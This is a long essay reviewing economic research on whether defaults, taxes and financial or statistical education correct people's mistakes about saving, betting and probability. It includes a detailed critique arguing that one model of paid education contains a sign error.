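In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined the long-run effects of automatic enrolment in nine American workplace pension plans. Some employees would have joined later anyway, so automatic enrolment only makes them join sooner. Others leave their jobs before they have a right to the employer's full contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. After accounting for this, the study found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by about 0.6 percent of income. Some plans also raised employees'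 contributions automatically each year, which added about another 0.3 percent of income. Only 40 percent of the employees subject to these increases accepted the first one.

Even money that stays in a pension may not be a net gain, because people can borrow more or save less elsewhere. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears and colleagues, 2024) studied small British employers that had to introduce automatic enrolment at different dates. For each month after enrolment, the average employee had an extra £32 to £38 in pension savings and an extra £7 in unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. The debt therefore offset about a fifth of the extra saving.

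Neither study shows whether the default makes people better off, because that depends on whose saving it changes. Someone who meant to join the pension but kept putting it off probably gains. Someone with an overdraft at 35 percent interest may have had good reason not to join, and loses if the default leads him to borrow more. He is like the unbiased person in the two-label example, but his extra pension contributions still count as a success when the results are averaged.

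### Sports betting

Mistakes are easier to identify in gambling, because researchers can compare what people expect to win with what they actually win. Matthew Brown, Nick Grasley and Mariana Guido did this in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, a field experiment with people who often bet on sports. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar staked. Participants also showed signs of poor self-control, though this affected their betting less than their optimism did.

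This optimism is better evidence of a mistake than probability weighting is, because it is a false belief about what the bets cost. Correcting the belief will not stop a bettor who enjoys betting enough to pay 7.5 cents per dollar for it, but a bettor who enjoys it less than that would be better off betting less.

Brown, Grasley and Guido estimate that the best corrective tax on sports betting is about twice as high as current taxes. But bettors' biases vary widely, so this tax would be too high for people who know what betting costs them and too low for the most optimistic. They estimate that a policy that removed each person's bias could therefore do better than the tax. They tried two ways of correcting the biases, both favoured by the gambling industry, and neither worked.

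## Can costly statistical education pay for itself in theory?

Correcting each bettor's mistake would do more good than a single tax if the correction worked and cost little. A course in probability is expensive, so a planner has to weigh the better choices it leads to against its cost. Beissner and colleagues model this trade-off and report that a planner should sometimes spend more than 9 percent of a society's wealth on education. Under the welfare measure they write down, however, the planner should spend nothing. Education can pay if the planner instead judges welfare by the true probabilities, and so treats probability weighting as a mistake.

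### Why anyone bets in the model

In the model, a group's total wealth is the same whatever happens, but each person's share may vary. Suppose an umbrella seller earns $30,000 in a wet year and $10,000 in a dry one, and an ice-cream seller earns the reverse. Together they always earn $40,000. They also agree on the chance of a wet year.

If both maximise expected utility and dislike risk, they should share their earnings so that each has the same income in both kinds of year. Economists call this full insurance. It is best because any arrangement in which people's incomes vary can be improved by giving each person their average income instead. The averages add up to the fixed total, so the group can afford them, and everyone who dislikes risk prefers a sure income to a gamble with the same average. A bet between two such people can only add risk, since whatever one gains on average the other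 loses.

Beissner and colleagues then add one person who weights probabilities. If her weighting curve has the usual inverted-S shape, she gives a small chance of a large gain more weight than the others do, so they can sell her a lottery ticket for more than its average payout. Both sides prefer this trade to full insurance, even though they agree on the odds and had no risk to share. Her income is then slightly lower most of the time, with a small chance of being much higher. The others usually make a small profit and occasionally take a large loss.

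Dislike of risk doesn't prevent this. An earlier paper, *(No-)Betting Pareto Optima Under Rank-Dependent Utility*, proves that in a two-person economy, whether the two should bet depends only on their weighting functions. The curvature of their utility affects how much they bet. A very small bet hardly changes how much an extra dollar matters to either person, so if they weight its outcomes differently, they can always find a stake small enough to please both.

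Only some shapes of weighting curve lead people to bet. The cautious man in the Allais example, who gave every probability p the weight p^1.3, would not bet in this economy. His curve is convex, so he gives too little weight to every chance of doing better, and Beissner and colleagues prove that full insurance remains best for a group with one such member. Although he departs from expected utility, a planner who wanted to stop people betting would have no reason to teach him statistics.

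The share of cases in which people are fully insured is also a poor guide to how much they bet and how much harm the betting does. With α = 0.8, the weighter's income is constant in about 90 percent of cases. With a stronger distortion, α = 0.4, the formula in the paper gives a constant income in about 94 percent of cases. She bets on rarer events, but for larger amounts.

### Paying to straighten the curve

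The planner can spend an amount M on teaching the weighter about probability. After the course, her weighting function is

T_M(p) = (1 − f(M))T(p) + f(M)p

where f(M) is the share of the distortion that the course removes. At f = 0 she weights probabilities as before, and at f = 1 she uses the true ones. Someone with α = 0.5 treats a 1 percent chance as 11.7 percent, and a course with f = 0.5 would bring this down to about 6.3 percent. The money comes out of the common total, which falls from w to w − M.

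In their numerical example, Beissner and colleagues set total wealth to 1 and assume that f(M) = 1 − (1 − M)^k with k = 20. Spending 1 percent of wealth then removes 18 percent of the distortion, and each further percent removes less than the one before. They report the following optima:

| Strength of weighting | Best spending, as a share of wealth | Share of the distortion removed |
|---|---|---|
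| α = 0.2 | 9.25% | 86% |
| α = 0.4 | 6.57% | 74% |
| α above 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from their formula for f. On this account, a planner should tolerate mild weighting and spend heavily to correct severe weighting. The course would help a planner who only wanted to reduce betting, but whether it raises welfare depends on how the planner values the bets it prevents.

### A two-person example

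Suppose A and B have a total wealth of 2, and each gets utility ln x from holding x. They can bet on an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening. B gives it a weight of 10 percent, while A gives it 20 percent, which corresponds to an α of about 0.57.

The best division by these weights makes an extra dollar worth the same to both of them in each case. If A holds a when the event happens, this requires

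0.2/a = 0.1/(2 − a)

so a = 1.333. If the event doesn't happen, the condition is 0.8/a = 0.9/(2 − a), and A holds 0.941. B holds the rest, which is 0.667 if the event happens and 1.059 if it doesn't.

Under full insurance, by comparison, each holds 1 and has a utility of ln 1 = 0. If each unit is $100,000, the bet gives A a 10 percent chance of winning $33,333 and a 90 percent chance of losing $5,882. She loses $1,961 on average, and B gains the same amount. By her own weights, she is still better off with the bet and would need at least about $908 to give it up. B would need at least about $1,096.

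The table shows what happens to the two people's combined utility as A learns, leaving out the cost of teaching her.

| A's education | Weight on the event | A's holding if it happens | A's holding if not | Combined utility by A's weights at that stage | Combined utility by true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.333 | 0.941 | +0.020 | −0.015 |
| Half | 15% | 1.200 | 0.971 | +0.006 | −0.005 |
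| Complete | 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

Education takes away a bet that is a gain under A's own weights but a loss under the true probabilities. The first half of the education prevents about two-thirds of that loss, because large bets do disproportionate harm.

Even when welfare is judged by the true probabilities, complete education isn't worth much here. If it costs a share m of total wealth and the two people split the rest equally, their combined utility is 2 ln(1 − m). When m is 0.0074, this equals the −0.0149 they have without education. A planner should therefore pay at most 0.74 percent of their wealth, or $1,484 out of $200,000.

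Education makes B worse off even if it is free, because he no longer profits from selling A her bet. Judged by the true probabilities, the bet is as good as a certain $97,454 for A and a certain $101,096 for B. Free education would leave each of them with $100,000, so A would gain $2,546 and B would lose $1,096. Both could be at least as well off as before only if the education cost less than about $1,450 and A paid for all of it and compensated B.

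### Why the printed objective favours no education

The planner in the paper chooses M to maximise the sum of everyone's utility, and measures the weighter's utility using the weights she has after the course. The second-to-last column of the table shows this sum for the two-person example. It falls from 0.020 to zero as A learns, so the planner would refuse the education even if it were free.

The same thing happens in every version of the model. Beissner and colleagues prove that, for any division of wealth, the weighter's utility after the course is a mixture:

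(1 − f(M)) × utility by her original weights + f(M) × utility by true probabilities

Write W(y) for the highest total utility the group can reach with wealth y when the planner uses her original weights, and E(y) for the highest total when the planner uses true probabilities. Write V(M) for the highest total after spending M. No single division can do better on each part of the mixture than the best division for that part, so

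V(M) ≤ (1 − f(M))W(w − M) + f(M)E(w − M)

Next, E(y) is never larger than W(y). The best division by true probabilities is full insurance, which gives the weighter a fixed amount. Probability weighting doesn't change the value of a fixed amount, so the same division is available under her original weights and is worth exactly as much. A mixture of W(w − M) and something no larger is at most W(w − M). Finally, people prefer more wealth to less, so W(w − M) is below W(w), which is the total with no education. Putting these steps together gives

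V(M) ≤ W(w − M) < W(w) = V(0)

for every M above zero. The best spending is therefore zero, however strongly the person weights probabilities and however well the course works. The proof needs no particular weighting curve or utility function beyond the paper's own assumptions.

Before turning to education, Beissner and colleagues also convert each person's bet into the sure amount they think it is worth. The sum of these amounts is zero when nobody weights probabilities, and grows as α moves away from 1. By this measure, probability weighting makes the group better off, because it creates opportunities for trade that both sides value. A planner who accepts this measure has no reason to pay for education that reduces those opportunities.

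Using the weighter's original weights throughout would not make the education pay for itself either. After the course, the group would have less wealth and would divide it no better, by those weights, than the best division available, so it would again end up below W(w).

### A reversed sign

The reported optima of 6.57 and 9.25 percent therefore do not maximise the stated objective. Beissner and colleagues most likely reversed a sign in the equation they solve to find the best M.

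Their example uses the utility function u(x) = −(1/β)e^(−βx), which is always negative but rises with x. Let τ be the weight the person originally gives to an outcome divided by its true probability. It is above 1 for the outcomes she overweights. After the course the ratio is f(M) + (1 − f(M))τ, so spending slightly more changes it at the rate f′(M)(1 − τ). Multiplying this by her utility gives the effect on her valuation of that outcome:

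f′(M)(1 − τ) × −(1/β)e^(−βx) = +(1/β)f′(M)(τ − 1)e^(−βx)

The paper has a minus sign in front of the last expression.

The sign determines whether learning counts as a gain or a loss. The person overweights her best outcomes, where e^(−βx) is small, and underweights her ordinary ones, where it is larger. Averaged over all outcomes, the correct expression is negative, so a straighter weighting curve makes her bet less attractive to her. The equation is meant to give the M at which the benefit of a little more education equals the cost of a little less wealth. With the correct sign, there is no benefit to offset the cost, so no M solves it. The printed equation has a positive solution only because its sign turns her loss into a benefit.

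Solving the equation as printed gives spending of roughly 8 percent at α = 0.4, roughly 11 percent at α = 0.2, and none above an α of about 0.75. This pattern is close to the one the paper reports, but the figures don't match exactly, so something else in the computation may also differ. The example's formulas also assume that the two people's β values add up to 1, but the stated values are 0.5 and 0.4. This smaller inconsistency changes the amounts slightly but doesn't affect the argument that the best spending is zero.

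No corrected version seems to have appeared. A University of Iowa catalogue record lists only the February preprint by Beissner and colleagues. The error affects only their claim that the planner should pay for education. It doesn't affect their analysis of why people bet, or their finding that education moves the group towards full insurance.

### Judging by true probabilities

The case for education becomes coherent if the planner evaluates the weighter's bets by expected utility at the true probabilities, both before and after the course. Beissner and colleagues come close to this view in a footnote, which says that for the purpose of education the weighting function represents a lack of information, not an attitude to risk. But their objective still uses her uncorrected weights in full before the course and in part afterwards. If those weights reflect a lack of information, the bets they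 lead to were bad for her even before she took the course.

Under the true-probability standard, education pays if the betting losses it prevents are worth more than the wealth it uses. Suppose a course that costs a share m of total wealth removes a share 1 − (1 − m)^k of A's distortion. With k = 20, as in the paper, no amount of spending is worthwhile in the two-person example. Spending the first 1 percent of total wealth removes only 18 percent of the distortion, and removing all of it is worth only 0.74 percent of total wealth.

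The first dollar of education pays for itself only if k is above about 86. With k = 200, the best course costs 0.28 percent of wealth and removes about 43 percent of the distortion. A and B then have $564 less to share, but A's choices improve enough to leave the pair better off by the equivalent of about $330. The planner stops well short of complete education because the remaining bets are small and do little harm.

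The weighting in the paper's own example is stronger, which leaves more for education to correct. At α = 0.4, removing all of the distortion would be worth about 4 percent of total wealth, measured by true probabilities. That is less than the 6.57 percent the paper recommends spending to remove three-quarters of it. With k = 20, the best spending by this standard is less than 1 percent of wealth and does very little good. Using true probabilities therefore justifies some spending on education, but not the published figures.

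The standard assumes, first, that weighting is a mistake and not a taste, which Allais and Buchak would deny. In *No-Betting Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2012) offer a way to judge bets that seems at first to avoid this dispute. They point out that when people trade because their beliefs conflict, rather than because their tastes differ, at least one of them may be wrong. They propose to count a trade as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify it for all of them.

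If we treat A as an expected-utility maximiser who believes the event has a 20 percent chance, her bet fails this test. With logarithmic utility, the bet is good for her only if the chance is above 17.4 percent and good for B only if it is below 12.4 percent, so no shared belief makes it good for both. But A and B both believe the chance is 10 percent, and if A's extra weight on the event is a legitimate taste, this shared belief justifies the trade for both. The test of Gilboa and colleagues gives the planner a good reason to distrust bets based on conflicting beliefs, but to apply it to A, the planner must first decide whether her weighting works like a belief or like a taste.

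The standard also assumes that A gets nothing from betting except the money. *Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets* (Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2026), a study of online gamblers, uses a model to explain why more accurate beliefs may reduce spending on bets only slightly when people enjoy betting for its own sake. If A's bet gave her $2,600 worth of excitement, she would be better off keeping it, even judged by the true probabilities.

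Finally, a planner who accepts this standard may have a cheaper way to stop the betting. When A and B each hold 1, A will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens, and B will sell one for anything above 10 cents. With a tax of 10 cents a ticket, no price suits both, so they stop betting and keep all their wealth. The tax equals A's bias in money terms. Nobody in this example has a good reason to bet, so the tax doesn't prevent any worthwhile bets.

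Outside the example, people with uneven incomes use similar contracts as insurance. A tax that also applied to those contracts would stop the umbrella seller and the ice-cream seller from sharing their risks. Education can avoid this problem, and A could apply what she learned to other decisions about risk. Those extra benefits are probably the best argument for a course over a tax, but the model has only one kind of decision, so it cannot measure them.

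### When people pay for their own education

In Beissner and colleagues' model, a planner decides how much education to provide, and everyone shares the cost. A wouldn't buy any on her own because, by her current weights, she would be paying for a course that deprives her of a bet worth $908. B would pay up to $1,096 to stop her from taking it.

Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn*, study a different kind of mistake, one that people may choose to correct by paying for education themselves. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options, only one of which is right. Each person sees all earlier choices and receives a private hint that is more likely than not to be correct. Untrained people treat every earlier choice as new evidence, even when the person who made it was only copying others. Training teaches people to allow for copying, and in one version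 of the model it also gives them a better hint.

Suppose the options are a red fund and a blue fund, and an untrained person's hint is right 70 percent of the time. The first two people get hints in favour of red and choose it. The third chooses red whichever fund her own hint favours, because the first two choices outweigh it, and the next nine do the same. Only the first two choices contain any information, so the correct odds in favour of red are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. An untrained observer counts all twelve choices as separate hints and gets (7/3)¹², or about 26,000 to 1.

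The thirteenth person can take a course that teaches her to read the choices correctly and gives her a hint that is right 90 percent of the time. Without the course, she would choose red and have an 84 percent chance of being right. Following the hint would raise that chance to 90 percent. If a right choice is worth $1,000 to her, the course is worth about $55.

Suppose she takes the course, gets a hint for blue, and chooses it. The correct odds are now about 1.7 to 1 for blue, because her one good hint outweighs the first two weaker ones. An untrained observer still puts the odds at about 2,900 to 1 for red. Without training, the fourteenth person would therefore choose red and be right only 38 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if he took the course. The course is worth about $520 to him.

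Fedyaeva and colleagues assume that training costs some people more than others, and prove that people take it whenever the cost is no more than the true gain in accuracy. Somebody will therefore eventually depart from a mistaken run of choices, as long as training stays valuable enough and some people can get it at low cost. If one person in twenty finds the course worth its cost, and a trained person goes against the run nine times in ten, the average wait is at most about 22 people. But the proof counts a single dissenting choice as a break. In the example, an untrained fifteenth person who sees one more choice of blue still finds red overwhelmingly more likely, so the run resumes.

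The paper argues that a planner can speed things up by subsidising the course. A subsidy of s makes people willing to train at any cost up to the gain in accuracy plus s. For a planner who considers only the person now choosing, the paper's formula for the best subsidy is

s = (gain in accuracy)/η − (private value of training)

where η is the share of the training cost that uses up real resources. The private value of training is the gain in accuracy, so when η = 1 the best subsidy is zero. Everyone for whom the course is worth its cost already takes it, and a subsidy would only bring in people for whom it isn't. If η = 0.5, because half the cost is a fee that passes from one person to another, the planner should offer a subsidy equal to the gain.

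When training uses real resources, the argument for a subsidy therefore depends on the benefit to later people. The thirteenth person's choice of blue is useful to anyone who knows how to interpret it, but she has no reason to consider this externality when deciding whether to pay for the course. The planner can correct it with a subsidy without knowing better than she does what is good for her.

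The result that people buy the right amount of training for themselves oddly assumes that the fourteenth person knows training would improve his chance of being right by 52 percentage points, even though he misreads the evidence so badly that he is 99.97 percent sure of red. A person who believed that the odds were 2,900 to 1 would see no point in paying to check. He would turn down the course because of the mistake that makes it valuable, and the $520 he overlooked would be an internality. The planner would then have a reason to subsidise training for this person's own sake, and might have to pay the whole cost to get him to attend.

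This argument for education is stronger than the one about A's bet, because the standard of success is less open to dispute. The fourteenth person wants the better fund, and he can find out later which one it was. A knows that her ticket has a 10 percent chance of winning, so even losing nine times out of ten would not show her that she was wrong to want it.

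## Does financial and statistical education improve decisions?

Beissner and colleagues assume in their model that spending 1 percent of a society's wealth on teaching removes 18 percent of the distortion in how someone weighs probabilities. Nobody has measured how much a real course removes, but researchers have run hundreds of studies of personal finance courses, which cover subjects such as budgeting, debt, compound interest and investment risk. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2013), in *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors*, estimate that these courses cost billions of dollars a year worldwide, including the value of what students could otherwise have done with the time.

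### Do courses change what people do?

Fernandes and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to average the results. They found 90 studies of courses and other educational programmes, and calculated that the programmes explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in people's saving, borrowing, investing and retirement planning.

This effect is small, though somewhat larger than it sounds. If half of all people have some emergency savings, a course that explains 0.1 percent of the variation in who has them would raise that share by about 3 percentage points. The effect was smaller in the 15 studies that assigned people to a course at random, which are the most reliable kind. It was equivalent to less than 1 percentage point, and Fernandes and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero.

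Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (2022), which analysed 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants. On average, courses raised financial knowledge by about 0.20 standard deviations and improved financial behaviour by about 0.10. In the emergency-savings example, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations is a rise of 5 percentage points. Kaiser and Menkhoff's earlier analysis, *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior* (2017), had found similar effects of 0.26 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.09 on behaviour.

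The two teams disagree partly because Kaiser and colleagues had five times as many randomised trials, and partly because the teams averaged the trials differently. Suppose one trial with 10,000 people finds no effect, and nine trials with 200 people each find an effect of 0.20. The average effect is 0.03 if every person counts equally, but 0.18 if every trial does. Fernandes and colleagues used weights close to counting every person equally, so the largest studies dominated their average. Kaiser and colleagues assumed that some courses really do work better than others, which brings the weights closer to counting every trial equally.

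The first average better estimates what the people in the trials gained, while the second better estimates what a typical course achieves. But the second is more vulnerable to publication bias, because small trials with disappointing results often stay unpublished. Fernandes and colleagues did find larger effects in smaller studies. Kaiser and colleagues adjusted for this bias and still found positive effects, so a small average effect on behaviour now seems more likely than none.

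It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that one hour of teaching just before a decision has as much effect as 12 hours ten months earlier. After about a year and a half, even 24 hours of teaching had no detectable effect. They therefore favour "just in time" education, such as a lesson on mortgages for people about to take one out. But their estimates compare different courses with each other, and only 29 papers reported the delay. Kaiser and colleagues found no sign that the effect fades quickly, though few of their trials followed people for more than 18 months.

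More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Is financial knowledge enough?* (Lorenz, Mauser and Zieser, 2025) reviews 68 studies from richer countries, 29 on children and teenagers and 39 on adults, and finds consistent gains in knowledge but mixed effects on behaviour. It also says that researchers often fail to report what a course taught, which makes it hard to explain why some courses work better than others. *Impact Evaluation of a Financial Education Experiment* (Teixeira de Melo, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a free five-session course for Portuguese adults, which improved knowledge by 0.25 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.28. The behavioural gain is nearly three times the average in Kaiser and colleagues' trials. But the participants had applied for the course and already knew more about finance than most Portuguese people, so a compulsory course might do less.

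Supporters of financial education also point out that people who know more about finance tend to manage their money better. In 111 studies that measured people's knowledge without teaching them, Fernandes and colleagues found that test scores explained 1.8 percent of the variation in behaviour, about 16 times as much as courses did. But the scores may partly reflect other traits. The three researchers surveyed 543 American adults about their finances and measured their numeracy, habit of planning ahead, confidence in looking for financial information and willingness to take investment risks. After they allowed for these traits, financial knowledge no longer significantly predicted four of the five behaviours studied, including having an emergency fund. Teaching people about finance may not change these traits.

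### The same payment described in two ways

As with pension defaults, a large rise in saving doesn't show that a course has left people better off. Passing a knowledge test doesn't show this either, since people may then ignore what they learned.

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) devised a way to measure mistakes directly. They asked people to value the same future payment twice. One description stated the payment, such as "We will pay you $16 in 36 days." The other described an investment that would produce it, such as $2 growing at 6 percent a day, compounded daily, for 36 days. Participants did not know that the two offers were equivalent, but anyone who understands compound interest should value them equally.

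Suppose a woman values $1 in 36 days at 75 cents today, so she values the $16 payment at $12. But when she sees the investment, she forgets that interest earns interest, and adds 12 cents a day to the original $2. She expects to receive only $6.32, so she values the investment at $4.74. If somebody offers it to her for $8, she turns down something that is worth $12 to her and loses $4. The most she could lose is the difference between her two valuations, $7.26, which happens when the price is just above $4.74.

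If r<sub>s</sub> is a person's valuation of the simple description and r<sub>c</sub> is the valuation of the complicated one, the measure of error is

|r<sub>c</sub> − r<sub>s</sub>|

The vertical bars mean that overvaluing an investment counts as an error just as much as undervaluing it. The measure's standard is the person's own valuation of the simple offer, so the planner doesn't have to decide how patient that person should be.

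The method also works when people have other biases. Suppose present bias, or doubt about whether the researchers will pay, makes the woman value every future payment at half what she otherwise would. Both of her valuations fall by half, and so does the difference between them. A course that removes a third of her error will still appear to remove a third. Researchers can therefore study how well people understand compound interest without first settling the dispute over present bias.

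### Lessons with and without practice

Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to test a compound interest lesson based on a popular investment guide. The lesson taught the "rule of 72", which estimates how long money takes to double by dividing 72 by the percentage interest rate. At 6 percent a day, for instance, money doubles about every 12 days, so $2 becomes about $16 after 36 days. The lesson also included a remark about the power of compound interest, attributed to Einstein, and stories of small investments that grew into fortunes.

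They ran two experiments with Americans who did small paid jobs online. The first, in 2014, had 504 participants, and the lesson was a video. The second, in 2018, had 401 participants. This time the researchers split the video into three parts and followed each with practice questions, six in all. When someone got an answer wrong, a computer program explained the likely mistake and suggested how to start again. In each experiment, a comparison group had a lesson on a different financial topic. Everyone then valued ten payments of $12 to $20 in both forms and took a test. The researchers paid many participants according to one of their choices.

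The table shows the averages, with valuations in cents per dollar of the future payment.

| | Video only: comparison group | Video only: taught group | With practice: comparison group | With practice: taught group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about compound interest, out of 5 | 1.96 | 3.41 | 1.85 | 3.45 |
| Valuation of the compound-interest description | 59 | 73 | 60 | 75 |
| Valuation of the simple description | 72 | 73 | 73 | 80 |
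| Difference between a person's two valuations | 24.4 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 18.6 |

By the usual standards, both lessons succeeded about equally. People learned the material and placed a higher value on investments that people tend to undervalue. But the video alone reduced the average error by only 1.6 cents per dollar, which could easily be due to chance. The version with practice reduced it by 7.1 cents per dollar, more than a quarter of the error.

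People who saw only the video still made mistakes, but these canceled out in the group's average. A typical person's two valuations were 23 cents apart after the lesson, even though the group valued both descriptions at about 73 cents on average. In the comparison group, about 60 percent undervalued the compound-interest investments, and the rest valued them correctly or too highly. The video raised valuations generally, which helped some of the people who would have undervalued the investments, led others to overvalue them, and made matters worse for people who would have overvalued them anyway. The lesson with practice raised valuations mainly among people who would otherwise have set them too low.

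Two shorter versions of the video help explain what went wrong. One kept the explanations but removed the stories and exhortations. People who watched it got 3.23 test questions right, almost as many as after the full video, but their valuations hardly changed. The other kept the stories and a brief introduction to compound interest but left out the rule of 72. Its viewers got only 2.46 questions right, yet they valued the investments at 78 cents on the dollar, more than people who saw the full video. The full video seems to have changed valuations mainly through its stories, rather than by teaching people how to calculate compound interest.

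The stories also reduced the average error, by about 4.7 cents. Ambuehl and colleagues attribute this to luck, because enough people happened to need a push towards higher valuations. A planner who considered only the average error would prefer this video to the full one, although its viewers understood less. Its benefits would probably not carry over to situations where people need to be more cautious, such as when an advertisement exaggerates an investment's growth.

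The evidence for practice has some weaknesses. The researchers ran the two experiments four years apart, and the participants in the second were older and had higher incomes. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference between improvements of 1.6 and 7.1 cents is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. The practice lesson also raised valuations of the simple payments from 73 to 80 cents, which complicates the comparison. Ambuehl and colleagues correct for this by expressing each error as a share of the person's valuation of the simple payment. The error then falls from 37.5 to 25.5 percent with practice and rises slightly from 34.6 to 37.2 percent without it, and the difference between the lessons is clearly significant.

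A more important limitation is that people made their choices immediately after the lesson, for small sums and at interest rates of 1 to 8 percent a day. The researchers chose periods of 36 and 72 days because these make the rule of 72 easy to use. The experiment shows that practice can help in favourable conditions, although almost three-quarters of the error remained even then. It doesn't show that the improvement lasts until someone chooses a pension.

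### Counting people instead of multiplying probabilities

Statistical training may be easier to remember if it uses whole numbers of people. A standard problem concerns a screening test for a disease that affects 1 percent of women. The test detects 80 percent of cases, but it also gives a positive result to 10 percent of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease? The correct calculation, known as Bayes's rule, is

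(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.075

When the physician David Eddy gave doctors a similar problem, most answered about 75 percent, which was ten times too high. They seem to have confused the chance that a sick woman tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive is sick.

The problem becomes easier with what psychologists call natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in an imagined group. In a group of 1,000 women, ten have the disease, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 99 also test positive. So 107 women test positive, and only eight of them, or about 7.5 percent, are ill. The arithmetic is the same as before, but it is easier to see that the false alarms greatly outnumber the real cases.

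In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer used a computer program to teach some students to turn probabilities into counts, using diagrams, and others to put the probabilities into Bayes's rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the students who learned to use counts improved more at first. Five weeks later they still solved most of the problems, while the others had lost much of what they had gained.

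This is a good example of a boost, because people can use the skill without the teacher's help. The skill lasted longer than a sceptic about financial education might expect, perhaps because the students solved problems themselves and received feedback, as in the more successful lesson on compound interest. But the new problems required the same kind of calculation, and the students knew they were taking a test. Ambuehl and colleagues found that people can answer such questions correctly without using the knowledge in their choices.

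Natural frequencies also correct errors in estimating a risk, but not any errors in weighting it. Suppose a woman learns the method and correctly concludes that her chance of having the disease is 7.5 percent. If she weights probabilities with α = 0.5, she will still give this chance a weight of about 20 percent when she decides whether to have a painful biopsy. She is much better off than if she had believed the chance was 75 percent. The method doesn't show whether reducing the weight from 20 to 7.5 percent would help her further.

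### Can people learn to weight probabilities differently?

Very few experiments have tested directly whether teaching reduces probability weighting, and the closest ones used practice instead of a course. In *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (2006), Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker had people repeatedly make choices like Allais's. Some saw the result of each gamble immediately after choosing, and their choices moved towards expected utility. The choices of people who had the same time to think but saw no results changed less.

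Van de Kuilen followed this up in 2009 with an experiment on 62 people that measured the weighting curve itself. The curve became significantly straighter among people who saw the outcome of each choice, but not among those who had to wait for it. The improvement depended on feedback, as it did in the lessons on compound interest.

It is harder to say what these people learned, because they knew the odds from the start. They may have discovered that winning and losing felt different from what they had imagined, which would support the view that their original weighting was a mistake. Or they may have begun to judge the gambles as a long series, like the lottery player who considers a year's tickets together. That change would give a planner no reason to correct how people weight a risk they face only once.

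People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn about a gamble only by sampling its results tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare events. A homeowner who has had no fire in 20 years may conclude that insurance is a waste of money. For rare losses, where insurance matters most, practice would probably have to use simulated outcomes, so that people could see thousands of years of fires in a few minutes.

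Ordinary financial education can change choices that economists often interpret as evidence of preferences. Melanie Lührmann and two colleagues randomly assigned German secondary-school pupils to a financial course and had them divide real money between earlier and later dates. Those who took the course made fewer time-inconsistent choices. The researchers think these pupils understood the choices better and considered the payments together with the rest of their money. If so, the course may have removed some apparent present bias without affecting how the pupils weigh an unpleasant task today against one tomorrow. Similarly, a study might find less probability weighting after a statistics course only because students paid more attention, since some apparent probability weighting comes from careless valuation.

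No experiment of this kind measures how much each extra dollar spent on teaching reduces distortion, which a planner would need to know to set an education budget. Most also don't measure whether the effect lasts a week.

### Who wants to learn?

If people could judge what a course was worth to them, a planner could charge its full cost and let them decide whether to take it. In *The Value of Financial Knowledge*, Gemmo, Michaud and Mitchell (2023) tested whether people can judge this, using a sample of 2,005 Canadians aged 25 to 80. Participants first divided an imaginary $30 between three investment funds with different average returns and risks. They then received another $30 for a second round, where their payment would depend on how the funds performed. Before investing, they could spend some of this $30 on a short lesson about spreading investments and comparing returns with risks.

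The researchers asked participants for the highest price they would pay for the lesson, up to $5. A computer then drew a random price. Anyone who had named more than this price bought the lesson at the price drawn, and everyone else went without. This method gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose someone values the lesson at $2 but says $3. If the price is $2.50, she has to buy it and loses 50 cents. If she says $1 and the price is $1.50, she misses a lesson that would have left her 50 cents better off. The random price also let the researchers measure the lesson's effect fairly, because chance decided who received it among people who had named the same amount.

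Almost a quarter of the participants didn't want the lesson even for free. People who scored better on a test of financial knowledge were willing to pay more for it, while people who rated their own knowledge highly were willing to pay less. This suggests some people turned down the lesson because they overestimated what they knew, and others because they didn't know enough to see its value.

The lesson reduced the share of people who split their money equally between the funds by about 50 percentage points. It also made people almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a more efficient portfolio than their old one, for example one with a higher return for the same risk. But the lesson raised the chance of an improvement by just 3 percentage points under Gemmo and colleagues' stricter test, which counts only changes that would be improvements whatever a person's attitude to risk. For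 most people, whether the new portfolio was better therefore depends on their attitude to risk.

People with better numerical and reasoning skills gained more from the lesson, but people willing to pay more for it did not gain more on average. They expected to earn higher returns by using what they learned, and many misjudged how well they could use it. Charging for the lesson would therefore not reliably direct it to the people it helps most. This mismatch also counts against Fedyaeva and colleagues' assumption that people know how much training would improve their choices. A subsidy could help people who underestimate the benefit, but it would only encourage those who overestimate it to waste more time.

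Making a course compulsory avoids the problem of people choosing whether to take it, but it may weaken the effect. According to Lorenz and colleagues, Kaiser and Menkhoff found that compulsory courses had smaller effects than voluntary ones. Fernandes and colleagues found no such difference, but only six of the studies they compared clearly involved students who had volunteered.

### Do courses return what they cost?

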